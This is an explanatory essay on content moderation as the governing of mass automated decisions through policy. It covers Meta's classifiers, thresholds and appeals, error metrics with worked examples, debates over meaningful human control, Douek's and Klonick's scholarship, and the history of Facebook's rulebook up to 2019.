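# Platform content moderation as a precedent for directing mass automated decisions through policy

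## How platforms decide billions of cases from written rules

Content moderation is the work of preventing, removing or limiting the spread of material that users post on an online service. On the largest services, people do only a small part of this work case by case. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, and Meta, which owns both services, says on its page *How technology detects violations* that most removals happen automatically. By late 2021 Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, according to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

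People still shape the results. They write the rules, set the confidence threshold at which a program deletes something, test the program and decide how users can appeal. Governing decisions this way, without deciding each case, is policy-level direction. Under decision-level direction, a person decides or approves every case. A few services do this for all content. Pornhub stated in its 2021 transparency report that staff reviewed every upload before it went live, and the children's app Lego Life works the same way. Ofcom says this is uncommon because it is expensive and users may dislike the wait.

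The legal scholar Kate Klonick, in *The New Governors* (2018), described Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as systems of governance, with detailed rules, trained people to apply them, and pressure from governments, the press and others that led to revisions. Software has since taken over much of the applying. By 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, machines made most moderation decisions. (The Board is an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's rulings.)

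### One post, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bleeding protester to Facebook with an angry caption about the police. The photograph may be news or may celebrate the injury, and the caption may be a complaint or a threat.

When Meta's staff write the Community Standards, the company's public rules on what users may post, they partly decide cases that have not yet arisen. Their main choice is how much the rules should cover. A ban on all nudity is fairly simple to enforce, but it removes harmless pictures along with harmful ones. X, formerly Twitter, allowed consensual adult nudity at the time of Ofcom's overview, so its staff had to define which nudity was allowed and handle borderline cases.

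Public rules are usually too general for reviewers to apply consistently, so some companies write operational guidelines, which are longer internal instructions that turn the rules into steps a reviewer or a model can apply. These guidelines add definitions, exceptions and examples, sometimes specific to one country. Ofcom notes that companies may not publish them, in which case the protester's photographer can read the rule but not the test a reviewer will use. People write both of these layers, and neither concerns a particular post.

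Once the photograph arrives, software compares it with a matching bank, a store of digital fingerprints of banned items that lets a platform remove every copy automatically. Meta's banks catch both exact and near-identical copies, and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists web links, text, images, audio and video among the items they cover. People decide what goes into a bank, but no one needs to review the copies it catches.

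A mistake about a single image at this point can work like a new policy, because software applies it to other copies. According to the Oversight Board, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's banks, and the software then removed the image across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

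The protester's photograph is new and matches nothing, so it passes to a classifier, a program that scores how likely it is that a post breaks a given rule. Engineers train classifiers on examples that people have already labelled. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. Staff choose the training examples and the confidence threshold, which is the score above which the platform acts automatically. If the photograph scores high enough, the platform can delete the post within seconds.

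A company can change a classifier's threshold without changing its written rules. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board, this made Meta less likely to miss violating posts, but it also led Meta to remove a great deal of content that broke no rule.

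The share of removals that software makes alone varies by rule. In the European Union, Meta removed 23.8 million user posts from Facebook between January and June 2025, 19.3 million of them (81%) by automated means. Spam made up nearly half of the total, and more than 99% of spam removals were automated. Without spam, the automated share was about 66%. It was 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement. A person is therefore fairly likely to be involved in any decision to remove the protester's caption for looking like a threat.

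Posts that look suspicious but score below the threshold for automatic removal join a queue for review. Meta ranks them by how severe the harm could be, how fast users are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Any such ranking involves a trade-off, which Ofcom illustrates with a post that is probably vicious hate speech and gets 100 views an hour, and a milder, less certain case that gets 10,000. Reviewing the first protects a few people from serious harm, while reviewing the second protects many from a mild harm that may not exist.

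People design the ranking, but whether anyone looks at the photograph depends on what else users upload that day. A report from another user does not guarantee human review either, since Meta's software handles some reports by itself. In a Syrian case summarised by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, a user reported one post three times in February 2023 for inciting violence. The post stayed up because Meta closed all three reports without human review. Meta told the Oversight Board that a report closes automatically if nobody has reviewed the content within 48 hours.

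If the photograph reaches the front of the queue, a reviewer decides whether it stays. Meta's *How review teams work* describes individual queues for reviewers, the routing of harder cases to people who know the language and the subject, and escalation to policy specialists. This is decision-level direction, although the reviewer is applying guidelines that somebody else wrote. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a habitual error by reviewers can become an error in the software.

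Users can normally appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules alone. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. When it is very high, as with the Colombian cartoon, someone should check the rule or the bank behind the removals. But the rate covers only decisions that users appealed, and a person does not always review the appeal. In 2023, Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza based on a classifier score, then rejected the user's appeal on the same kind of evidence, with no human review at either stage.

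### How platforms measure their errors

Appeals are a poor guide to how many mistakes platforms make, because many users never appeal and nobody appeals a violation that went unnoticed. Platforms therefore have people label samples of content.

Precision is the share of a platform's enforcement actions that were correct under its own rules. Every false positive, an action taken against content or an account that broke no rule, lowers it. Precision doesn't measure whether the rules are good, so a platform can enforce a foolish rule with perfect precision. Meta's *Precision* explains how the company estimates its own. Staff draw a sample of posts on which Meta has acted, and people label each one as violating or not. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break a tie. Meta then publishes a range to account for sampling uncertainty.

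Recall, the share of all violating content that the system catches, is harder to measure because the platform has not found the violations it missed. To estimate it, a company would need to sample ordinary posts as well as removed ones, and when violations are rare, even a very large sample contains only a few of them.

Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating content, measures missed violations by how often people see them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines it for the image-sharing service Pinterest as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so one bad post with a million views counts as much as a million bad posts with one view each. Facebook (2019) argued for the measure because it includes both posts the company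 removed too late and posts it never detected. Facebook (2021) contrasted it with the "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that the company had found before any user reported it. That rate was above 97%, but it did not measure what the company had missed.

All of these figures depend on the people or programs that do the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) record that the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. No single measure is enough, because a platform that deleted every post would have perfect recall and zero prevalence, but almost all of its removals would be wrong.

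### What a threshold does

A hypothetical example shows how improving one of these measures can worsen another. Users upload 1 billion posts, of which 1 million (0.1%) break a rule and 999 million do not. The same classifier can run at either of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of violations caught (recall) | 90% | 60% |
| Share of innocent posts wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
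| Correct removals | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Violations missed | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Precision | about 47% | about 86% |

At the lower threshold the classifier makes a mistake on only one innocent post in a thousand, which sounds excellent, and yet more than half of its removals are wrong. The reason is that innocent posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1. If *b* is the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the recall and *f* the share of innocent posts wrongly flagged, then

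precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. If only one post in 10,000 broke the rule, the lower threshold would give a precision of about 8%. The assumed rate of 0.1% is plausible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, though this figure counts views rather than posts.

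The choice of denominator can also flatter a system. Meta has stated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. The invented classifier meets that standard even at its lower threshold, since 999,000 is just under 0.1% of a billion. (Meta's own published precision is far better than 47%, at around 91% for Facebook in the first half of 2026.)

Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one spares 899,100 innocent posts and lets through another 300,000 violations, or about one for every three innocent posts spared. Many people would accept that trade for a rule against mild insults, but hardly anyone would for a rule against images of child abuse. A better classifier could reduce both kinds of error, but with this one, whoever set the threshold had to choose between them without seeing a post.

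### When setting the policy amounts to control

This person did not necessarily control the removals, because someone can start a process whose results depend little on what they wanted. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to distinguish starting such a process from controlling it. The paper is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but its account is meant to cover automated decision-making more widely. It proposes two necessary conditions for control.

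They call the first condition tracking. A system meets it when its decisions respond to the reasons of the people meant to direct it and to the facts relevant to those reasons, so that different reasons or facts would have led to different decisions. Good results alone do not prove this. One of their examples is a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A moderation classifier could fail in the same way if it learned to detect blood when the policy concerned the glorification of violence. It might do well on most posts and still remove the protester's photograph.

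Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking can be imperfect and that in practice someone must set a "reasonable threshold" of reliability for the purpose, but they give no number. They allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, as well as those of the person operating the system.

That last point is contested. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each individual attack, which is the strictest form of decision-level direction. Roorda, as cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, holds the opposing view that commanders can keep sufficient control by following a proper targeting procedure in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander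 may follow them without understanding what the weapon can do. They also don't think a human's presence is enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control over the decisions they take part in.

The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its likely effects, and that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, no one meets both requirements. There is then a responsibility gap, even if everyone meant well.

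Such a gap can easily arise in moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, a 2026 page on the company's plans for newer AI systems, assigns human experts to write policy, train models, measure performance and make the most serious decisions. But having those experts is not enough for tracing. In the invented example, an engineer might know that the lower threshold will remove 999,000 innocent posts but think the policy team should decide how many are acceptable. The head of policy might answer publicly for the rule without ever having seen the figure.

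A system can meet both conditions without doing good. A platform would meet them if its software faithfully carried out a bad policy under an executive who understood it and accepted the blame. Applying the conditions to an actual platform therefore means asking only whether its decisions would have changed if the policy-makers' reasons had been different, and whether a particular person knew what the system would do and had to answer for it.

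## The argument for judging the system rather than the single decision

The systems view holds that people should judge content moderation by its design and its overall pattern of errors. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made the case for it in two law review articles. Most public arguments about moderation concern single posts. When a platform deletes a famous photograph or leaves up a threat, critics treat the mistake as proof that its moderation has failed. If the systems view is right, the staff who set rules and thresholds may be doing their job well even though their platform makes thousands of wrong decisions a day. Correcting every mistake that reaches the newspapers would not show that they are doing it well.

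### Choosing which errors to make

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) begins with the volume of moderation. In the last three months of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million items, or over 2.4 billion counting spam and fake accounts. Courts get speech cases wrong too, and they have far more time for each one. Douek takes up Mike Masnick's argument, made in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019) on his technology blog Techdirt, that any company will make mistakes, however careful it is. If Meta got 99.9% of its 100 million daily enforcement attempts right, it would still make 100,000 mistakes a day, and a reporter looking for an absurd one would find it.

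Showing that a platform made a mistake therefore proves little. Douek wants critics to ask what error rate is acceptable for a given rule, and whether the platform should prefer to remove too much or too little. Facebook's 2020 ban on advertisements for face masks, for example, blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff and still let scammers through. A stricter ban would have stopped more scammers but also blocked more volunteers, and a looser one would have done the reverse.

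Platform staff already work this way. Douek cites Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, who has explained that policy teams test different rules and compare how many false positives each produces. This makes the error rate part of the policy from the start.

Courts also choose between errors. In Douek's account, American free speech law errs almost entirely in one direction, because judges would rather protect some harmful speech than let the state punish lawful speech. She thinks platforms can't copy this, since at their scale it would mean leaving nearly everything up. On *The Sunday Show*, a technology policy podcast, she told Hendrix (2022) that moderation is easy for a government at the opposite extreme, one that doesn't mind false positives. Chinese censors, for example, could suppress discussion of the tennis player Peng Shuai's disappearance by removing every mention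 of tennis.

The kind of error a platform prefers can change with events. Before some elections, and before the trial over George Floyd's death, Facebook announced that it would slow the spread of posts and enforce its rules more strictly against inflammatory content. Platforms say they don't do this all year because it produces more false positives. Douek told Hendrix that this was a reasonable trade-off to debate, but that outsiders had no data to check it.

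Douek argues that breaking up the platforms would not solve this problem, because it would only spread the same volume of speech over more companies. She is right about the volume, although moderators who knew a smaller community well might make fewer mistakes per post. She concedes that a company could use the fact that errors are inevitable to excuse careless enforcement and too little investment.

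### Decisions made before anyone posts

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek 2022) argues against what Douek calls the standard picture of moderation, in which a company writes rules as a legislature would, moderators apply them to posts as judges would, and dissatisfied users appeal. She prefers to call the work "mass speech administration". Many of the choices that determine what people can say and see come before anyone posts, and reviewing individual posts will not reveal them.

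Some removals have little to do with the content of a post. After the 2016 US election, platforms began to remove groups of accounts for working together under false identities. Much of what the Russian accounts circulated was harmless in itself, and Douek gave Hendrix the example of a Bernie Sanders colouring book. A reviewer who saw only a page of it on appeal would find no violation, even if the platform had good reason to remove the accounts that circulated it.

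Other choices involve no removal. Twitter began asking users who were about to share an unread article whether they wanted to read it first, and reported that 40% more people then opened the article. Platforms also choose which fact-checkers to rely on. Douek said she had looked hard but could not find out how often TikTok removed videos because of fact-checkers' findings, or which languages the fact-checkers worked in.

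Complaints also reveal little about groups whose members do not want to complain. Many of the conversations that led up to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 took place in private groups. Their members were breaking the rules together and had no reason to report one another.

### Who appeals

Even the people who do complain are not representative of everyone moderation affects. Douek told Hendrix that, according to an early quarterly report from the Oversight Board, users had filed about 20 appeals to restore their own posts for every appeal to remove someone else's. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate when it removed posts than when it left them up. People care more about their own posts. A company that adjusted its system to satisfy the people who appeal would tend to leave more posts up, even when those posts harm others.

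The same bias distorts the reversal rate. At the lower threshold, about 53% of the hypothetical classifier's removals are wrong. Suppose that reviewers decide every appeal correctly, and that 5% of wronged users and 1% of rule-breakers appeal. The reversal rate will be 85%. If 10% of rule-breakers appeal instead, it will be 36%, even though the classifier has made the same decisions.

In general, let *e* be the share of removals that were wrong, *w* the share of wronged users who appeal and *g* the share of rule-breakers who appeal. Then

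reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*g*).

This equals *e* only if both groups appeal equally often.

| Classifier | Removals that were wrong | Wronged users who appeal | Rule-breakers who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower threshold | 53% | 5% | 1% | 85% |
| Lower threshold | 53% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| Higher threshold | 14% | 5% | 1% | 45% |

Reversal rates can therefore rank two platforms in the wrong order. A platform with the lower threshold and persistent rule-breakers would report a reversal rate of 36%, while one with the higher threshold might report 45%, even though the first platform's removals are wrong nearly four times as often.

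Douek concludes that giving users more individual process produces "accountability theatre". A successful appeal restores one post but doesn't change the threshold or the training data. She told Hendrix she knew of no evidence that longer procedures made decisions more accurate, and said they would certainly slow moderation down. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe had nonetheless proposed more notices, reasons and human appeals, often with reports on how many posts each company removed. Facebook and YouTube supported such reports, but Douek had read many of them and was "none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforced its rules.

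### Remedies that change the design

Cory Doctorow's blog post *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022) summarises the remedies in a draft of Douek's second article. One is to separate the staff who enforce the rules from the staff whose success depends on growth or political lobbying. News reports had described Facebook's lobbyists and growth teams interfering with moderators' decisions. Users could contest those decisions one at a time, but Douek would rather remove the opportunity to interfere, as rules for banks and government agencies do. The separation would help removals track the written policy, which they don't do if a lobbyist can protect a useful politician from it.

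Companies would also publish annual plans explaining what their rules are for, how they will enforce them and how they will guard against failures. Writing a plan makes staff think about risks in advance and leaves a record of their reasons. The record would help trace responsibility, since an executive who had signed a plan stating an expected error rate would struggle to claim later that they didn't know errors would occur.

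Companies would regularly check their own decisions, a practice called quality assurance, to see whether the plan was working, and a public agency would carry out audits. Companies would have to keep data on how they make decisions. They would disclose where their errors cluster, how well alternatives to removal work, and how often governments use special channels to ask for removals.

If claims were aggregated, a reviewer would look for a common cause across all removals under a given rule over a given period, rather than decide whether to restore one post. In the Colombian cartoon case, such a review could have led directly to the faulty entry in Meta's matching bank, without anyone having to decide each user's appeal separately.

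These proposals leave the hardest choices to the companies. Douek told Hendrix that an American law setting error rates for platforms would be unconstitutional, so a regulator could do little more than make a company explain how it would enforce its own rules. She hopes that disclosure will help bring about stronger regulation, as published privacy policies did for privacy. Doctorow admired the diagnosis but found the critique "a lot crisper than the recommendations", and he has a point, because a company could publish a plan for mediocre enforcement and then carry it out.

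### The same problem in welfare offices

Lawyers were arguing about whether to judge the system or the single decision long before social media. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Simon, in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*, points out that the Court kept an idea of fairness that came mainly from private lawsuits, in which individuals bring claims on their own behalf and someone outside the ordinary administration decides them.

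Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who studied Social Security disability claims in the 1970s, doubted that this model could make a mass programme accurate, because hearings reach only the claimants who ask for them. He wanted agencies to manage accuracy directly, by checking ordinary decisions and correcting the causes of error. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) defended good administration as a form of justice in its own right. Douek's argument about platforms has much the same structure.

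The idea gained acceptance in government. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies systematically review adjudicators' work. It said reviewers should look for misapplied law, inconsistency between adjudicators, and barriers that keep people from taking part. Appeals are unlikely to reveal those barriers because the people affected may never file one.

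The best evidence on whether quality review works is discouraging. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, studied a programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits. Full-time staff lawyers checked a randomly selected 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. Random selection made the programme a natural experiment, because the checked drafts should otherwise have been no better or worse than the rest.

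In an early version of the study, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) reported that across nearly 600,000 cases the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Internal records suggested that this was probably by design, because meeting the target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. If accuracy means the share of checked drafts in which the lawyers find no error, each error they report lowers the figure.

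In a longer account, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the same researchers (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) conclude that the veterans' board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames is a former chief of the office that ran the programme.

The experiment could not detect a general improvement in judges' decisions, which matters for Douek's case because that is what supporters of the systems view hope for. If judges had learned from the lawyers' comments and improved all their decisions, checked and unchecked drafts would have improved together, and comparing them would have shown no effect. But the internal records do not suggest that the programme was devoted to teaching judges, and anyone who proposes quality assurance for platforms has to explain why a company's accuracy figure would be less misleading than this one.

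Individual claims in the same benefits system have done more for the people who bring them. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that supplemental claims, which let veterans who have lost return with new evidence, rose from 50,102 in the 2019 fiscal year to 685,669 in 2025. Roughly half won at least partial relief. The firm has an interest in the subject, and new evidence can change a result without showing that the first decision was wrong. Even so, a procedure that helps hundreds of thousands of people a year is more than theatre to them. The figures also support Douek in part, because the law generally keeps lawyers out until after the first decision, so later claims have to make up for weak files.

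Veterans' law also shows that mechanisms like aggregated claims can be fragile. Wagner (2025) argues that a 2022 appeals court ruling, *Skaar v. McDonough*, effectively ended class actions for veterans on appeal by imposing new jurisdictional requirements on class members. Wagner wants the court that hears veterans' appeals to adopt rules for joining and consolidating cases instead. On a platform, a similar restriction could exclude most of the people an aggregated claim is meant to reach, since few of them will have appealed.

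Ames and colleagues recommend combining better internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected, because they don't think courts can repair mass decision-making from outside and don't trust agencies to do it alone. This is more complicated than shifting from appeals to administration, but it fits the evidence better.

### Klonick's reply

Kate Klonick, whose article *The New Governors* had served as a leading example of the standard picture, responded to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She argues that no such picture exists in the scholarship. Douek's evidence for it was a footnote citing eight works, and Klonick puts several of the quotations back in context. Rebecca MacKinnon's 2012 book compares Facebook's policy staff to lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but the same passage describes a system of automated detection and human review.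 Kyle Langvardt, whom Douek quoted on lawyers' fondness for hearings, went on to say that individual challenges would not lead to anything systemic. Klonick herself had written in 2018 that software did the vast majority of moderation.

Klonick has the stronger argument about the scholarship. This weakens Douek's proposals only slightly, because the bills that Douek criticises did promise individual notices and appeals, wherever legislators got the idea. Klonick blames the press and the legislators. She also agrees with much of Douek's underlying complaint, including that individual decisions are an imperfect way to change a system and that the remedy often comes too late and offers too little.

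Klonick also objects that Douek's conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If moderation is a system, single decisions and appeals are parts of it, and anyone who wants to understand the whole has to study them too. Klonick fears that treating the two approaches as rivals will deprive users of protections that activists spent years winning. She quotes Douek's earlier view that the Oversight Board could carefully scrutinize important decisions that companies had been making in private.

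Klonick then argues that the remedies are theatre too, since annual plans, compliance reports and audits are also performed for an audience. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, where closer observation can lead workers to hide what they do, so managers learn less. The veterans' board is an even closer example. It had random selection, full-time reviewers and a published goal, but it still produced an appearance of accuracy.

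Klonick's most serious objection is to the role Douek would give a public agency in assuring the "quality" of moderation. Douek admits that people disagree deeply about what quality means, but argues that not trying to define it would be worse. Klonick thinks letting an agency enforce an undefined standard over citizens' speech could be much worse, particularly in the automated part of moderation that the public can't see. An official who dislikes a protest movement might be able to get its posts removed without ordering it, by finding that a platform's "quality" was poor because it left too many of them online.

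Douek's proposal is narrower than this at first, since the agency would check companies against their own rules. But Klonick quotes Douek as expecting the process to lead to "more specific standards and mandates". The main question is whether an agency can inspect how well a company measures its errors without influencing which errors the company prefers. It could plausibly require random samples, independent labelling and honest reporting without setting a target. But if it ranked companies by the results, they would have a reason to guess which errors it disliked.

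Ari Waldman welcomed the systems view in a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, but warned that compliance programmes can turn into managerial routine and performance. Lawfare's *Content Moderation’s Legalism Problem* (2023) calls demands for firmer standards justified but "a double-edged sword". According to the article, platform staff often see themselves as building a system of justice, so the legal model that Douek criticises is also part of how they understand their own work.

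Douek has since given more credit to the Meta Oversight Board, an institution built on single cases. Despite its skeptical title, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) grants that the Board has achieved meaningful reforms to Meta's moderation systems. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* goes further and treats some design features that critics dislike as strengths, because they help the Board extend its influence.

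### How much appeals add

The weaker of Douek's two claims about appeals is that a company cannot use them to measure how well its system works. This is correct even if reviewers make no mistakes, because the reversal rate depends on who chooses to appeal. The company needs random samples of its decisions instead.

The argument is much less convincing in its stronger claim, that appeals add little, because a random sample that estimates common errors well can still be bad at finding rare ones. Suppose one faulty entry in a matching bank causes 500 of the hypothetical classifier's 1,899,000 removals. A random sample of 10,000 removals would contain only two or three of them, scattered among more than 5,000 other mistakes. If 5% of the affected users appeal, 25 people will have complained about the same image. Software can group those appeals by the image's fingerprint, and a staff member can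 then look at the entry.

Douek partly accepts this. Hendrix quotes her as writing that individual errors may be "the canary in the coal mine" for a systemic failure. But a warning is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. Many appeals systems send the result only to the user. An aggregated claim is one way to make sure it also reaches the people who can change the rule, the bank or the threshold, and appeals handled this way are part of policy-level direction.

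### What a wronged user is owed

The argument for judging the system leaves open what a platform owes a person whose harmless post it removed. Douek observes that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision. If a platform chose its threshold carefully, and every other setting would do more harm, a user it wrongs by accident may have no grounds to object to the threshold.

Even if the overall error rate is acceptable, the user can still object if the company learns of the mistake and doesn't correct it. A platform accepts some false positives because it can't identify them in advance without letting through too many violations. That reason no longer applies once a reviewer has identified one, and restoring the post takes almost no effort.

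Users therefore need some way to report mistakes to the company. How elaborate it should be depends on the stakes, and Douek herself makes room for individual process. She thinks light procedures may be enough when a platform adds an information link to every post on a subject, but calls for robust protections before it removes a whole account, since that can significantly affect the person. US courts take a similar approach to government benefits under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the individual's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the burden on the government.

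If a person spent one minute on each of the roughly seven million hate speech appeals that Meta received in February 2024, the work would take about 117,000 hours, or roughly 730 full-time reviewers for the month. Meta is large enough to pay for that, but the same reviewers might prevent more harm by checking posts that nobody had appealed. Douek also told Hendrix that she wanted evidence before assuming that a human appeal would be more accurate, because people make mistakes too.

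Values other than accuracy may also be at stake. Mashaw, who had done much to promote quality control, criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976 for leaving out values such as dignity and equality. People who lose an account that holds years of family photographs may reasonably want to know which rule they broke and to answer the accusation, even if their answer rarely changes the result. Equality matters because an error rate that looks acceptable overall can be intolerable for the people who bear most of the errors. If a platform wrongly removes 1% of all posts but 20% of those in one dialect, its speakers have grounds for complaint despite the low overall rate.

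A successful appeal should also help people who never made one. When a reviewer finds that a faulty entry in a media-matching bank or a misread word caused a removal, the company can usually find every other post it removed for the same reason. If it restored only the post of the user who appealed, the other users would be worse off merely because they didn't appeal.

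## Facebook's rulebook and its contracted reviewers, 2009 to 2019

When Dave Willner joined Facebook's small content moderation team in 2009, the team worked from a single page of guidance. It listed "things like Hitler and naked people" to delete, Willner told Klonick, but gave no reasons. Charlotte Willner, who had started a year earlier, recalled being taught mostly to take down any post that made her feel bad in her gut. Facebook had not yet published any Community Standards. *The New Governors*, the article Klonick and Douek later argued over, draws on interviews with the people who replaced that page.

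Lawyers would call the gut-feeling principle a standard, because it states a purpose and leaves the person applying it to judge. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, while a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, which anyone can apply mechanically. People can fit a standard to unusual cases, but they will disagree about what it requires, and some will apply it according to their prejudices. Rules are easier to enforce and leave less room for prejudice, but they forbid some harmless acts, such as driving 70 on an empty road, and allow some harmful ones, such as driving 60 in thick fog.

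The gut-feeling standard worked well enough while Facebook's moderators resembled its users. Willner told Barrett (2020), for the New York University Stern business school report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, that both groups were mostly students or recent graduates, so the moderators generally understood what they were looking at. Then mobile phones brought in users from many more countries, and complaints grew beyond what the team could handle. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and another in Hyderabad, India, in 2010, and began to hire moderators through outside contractors. Willner said the company chose contractors because they were cheaper and their numbers were easier to change.

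Willner pointed out that forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist, and the new moderators had much less in common with one another. Separate rules for each country would not have helped, because users from different countries took part in the same conversations. If a Greek user insulted Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reported it, a moderator would not know which country's rules to apply.

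### Writing rules for strangers

In 2009 Willner worked out the logic behind the one-page list and turned it into a document of about 15,000 words. Every moderator was supposed to reach the same decision about the same post, so the document had to describe things a moderator could see. In Willner's example, a company can tell people to delete photographs of orange hats but not photographs of ugly clothes.

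Jud Hoffman, who joined as global policy manager, helped turn the draft into operational guidelines and publish a shorter set of Community Standards. His team removed a threat of violence if it included at least three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. In 2012, a moderator for one of Facebook's contractors leaked a version of the guidelines that gives, as an example, a threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not count as credible.

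Tests like this are easy to apply but can give ugly results. *Custodians of the Internet* (Gillespie, 2018) describes training documents, published by the Guardian in 2017, that let a post explaining how to snap a woman's neck stay up. By Hoffman's test, the post has a method but no time, place or particular target. The 2012 guidelines allowed pictures of crushed heads "as long as no insides are showing".

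An episode in Hyderabad shows why Facebook accepted such results. The new team there had a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, which ended with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman told Klonick, the team was deleting pictures of people kissing with open mouths. Hoffman called these decisions incorrect, although the moderators had followed the last instruction. The decisions conflicted only with the unwritten taste of Facebook's American staff.

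Klonick compares trained moderators to judges, who learn to set their own reactions aside. As evidence that training can do this, Klonick cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave people legal problems designed to provoke political bias. Judges of different political views largely agreed on the answers, while law students and members of the public divided along political lines. But judges have spent years in the law, whereas Christopher Gray, who began moderating for a Dublin contractor in 2017, described his training to Barrett as eight days of cursory PowerPoint presentations. A member of Facebook's policy team told Gillespie that moderation was like UPS, the parcel company, rather than a courtroom.

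### How a hard case became a rule

By the mid-2010s Facebook had three tiers of moderators. Tier 3 did most of the daily reviewing, typically from call centres in countries such as the Philippines, India, Ireland and Mexico. These reviewers could delete a post as a violation, leave it up, or send it to Tier 2. Tier 2 consisted of supervisors and specialists, who also handled urgent matters such as suicide threats and rechecked random samples of Tier 3's decisions. Tier 1, the top tier, consisted of lawyers and policy staff, mostly in Texas and California.

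Reviewers could escalate a case when they were unsure. Facebook also gave the same post to several Tier 3 reviewers and sent it to Tier 2 if they disagreed. Reviewers had to escalate some subjects even when they were sure, and the 2012 list of these included child nudity, Holocaust denial and maps of Kurdistan.

The policy team usually answered a question referred to it with a new rule, which it sent to all reviewers in the next version of the guidelines. Hoffman recalled that users posted something unforeseen every day, and that the team had to respond quickly without reversing itself every week. Two versions of the guidelines leaked in 2012. The second changed the rules on altered photographs, animal insides and how to tell the flag of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, from that of Kurdistan. By 2018 the document was more than 80 pages long.

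YouTube's rules grew in much the same way. In 2007 Nicole Wong, who worked on moderation decisions at Google, YouTube's owner, took down an untitled video of a man being beaten. After learning that the man was an Egyptian protester and that the video documented a human rights abuse, Wong restored it and added another exception to the rule against violence.

A few people in California could change what thousands of reviewers did the following week, which is a fairly pure form of directing decisions through policy. The weakness was that most cases reached those few people because someone was in doubt or two reviewers disagreed. When a clear rule gives a bad result, reviewers have no doubts and don't disagree, so the people who wrote it may never hear about the problem.

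### The napalm photograph

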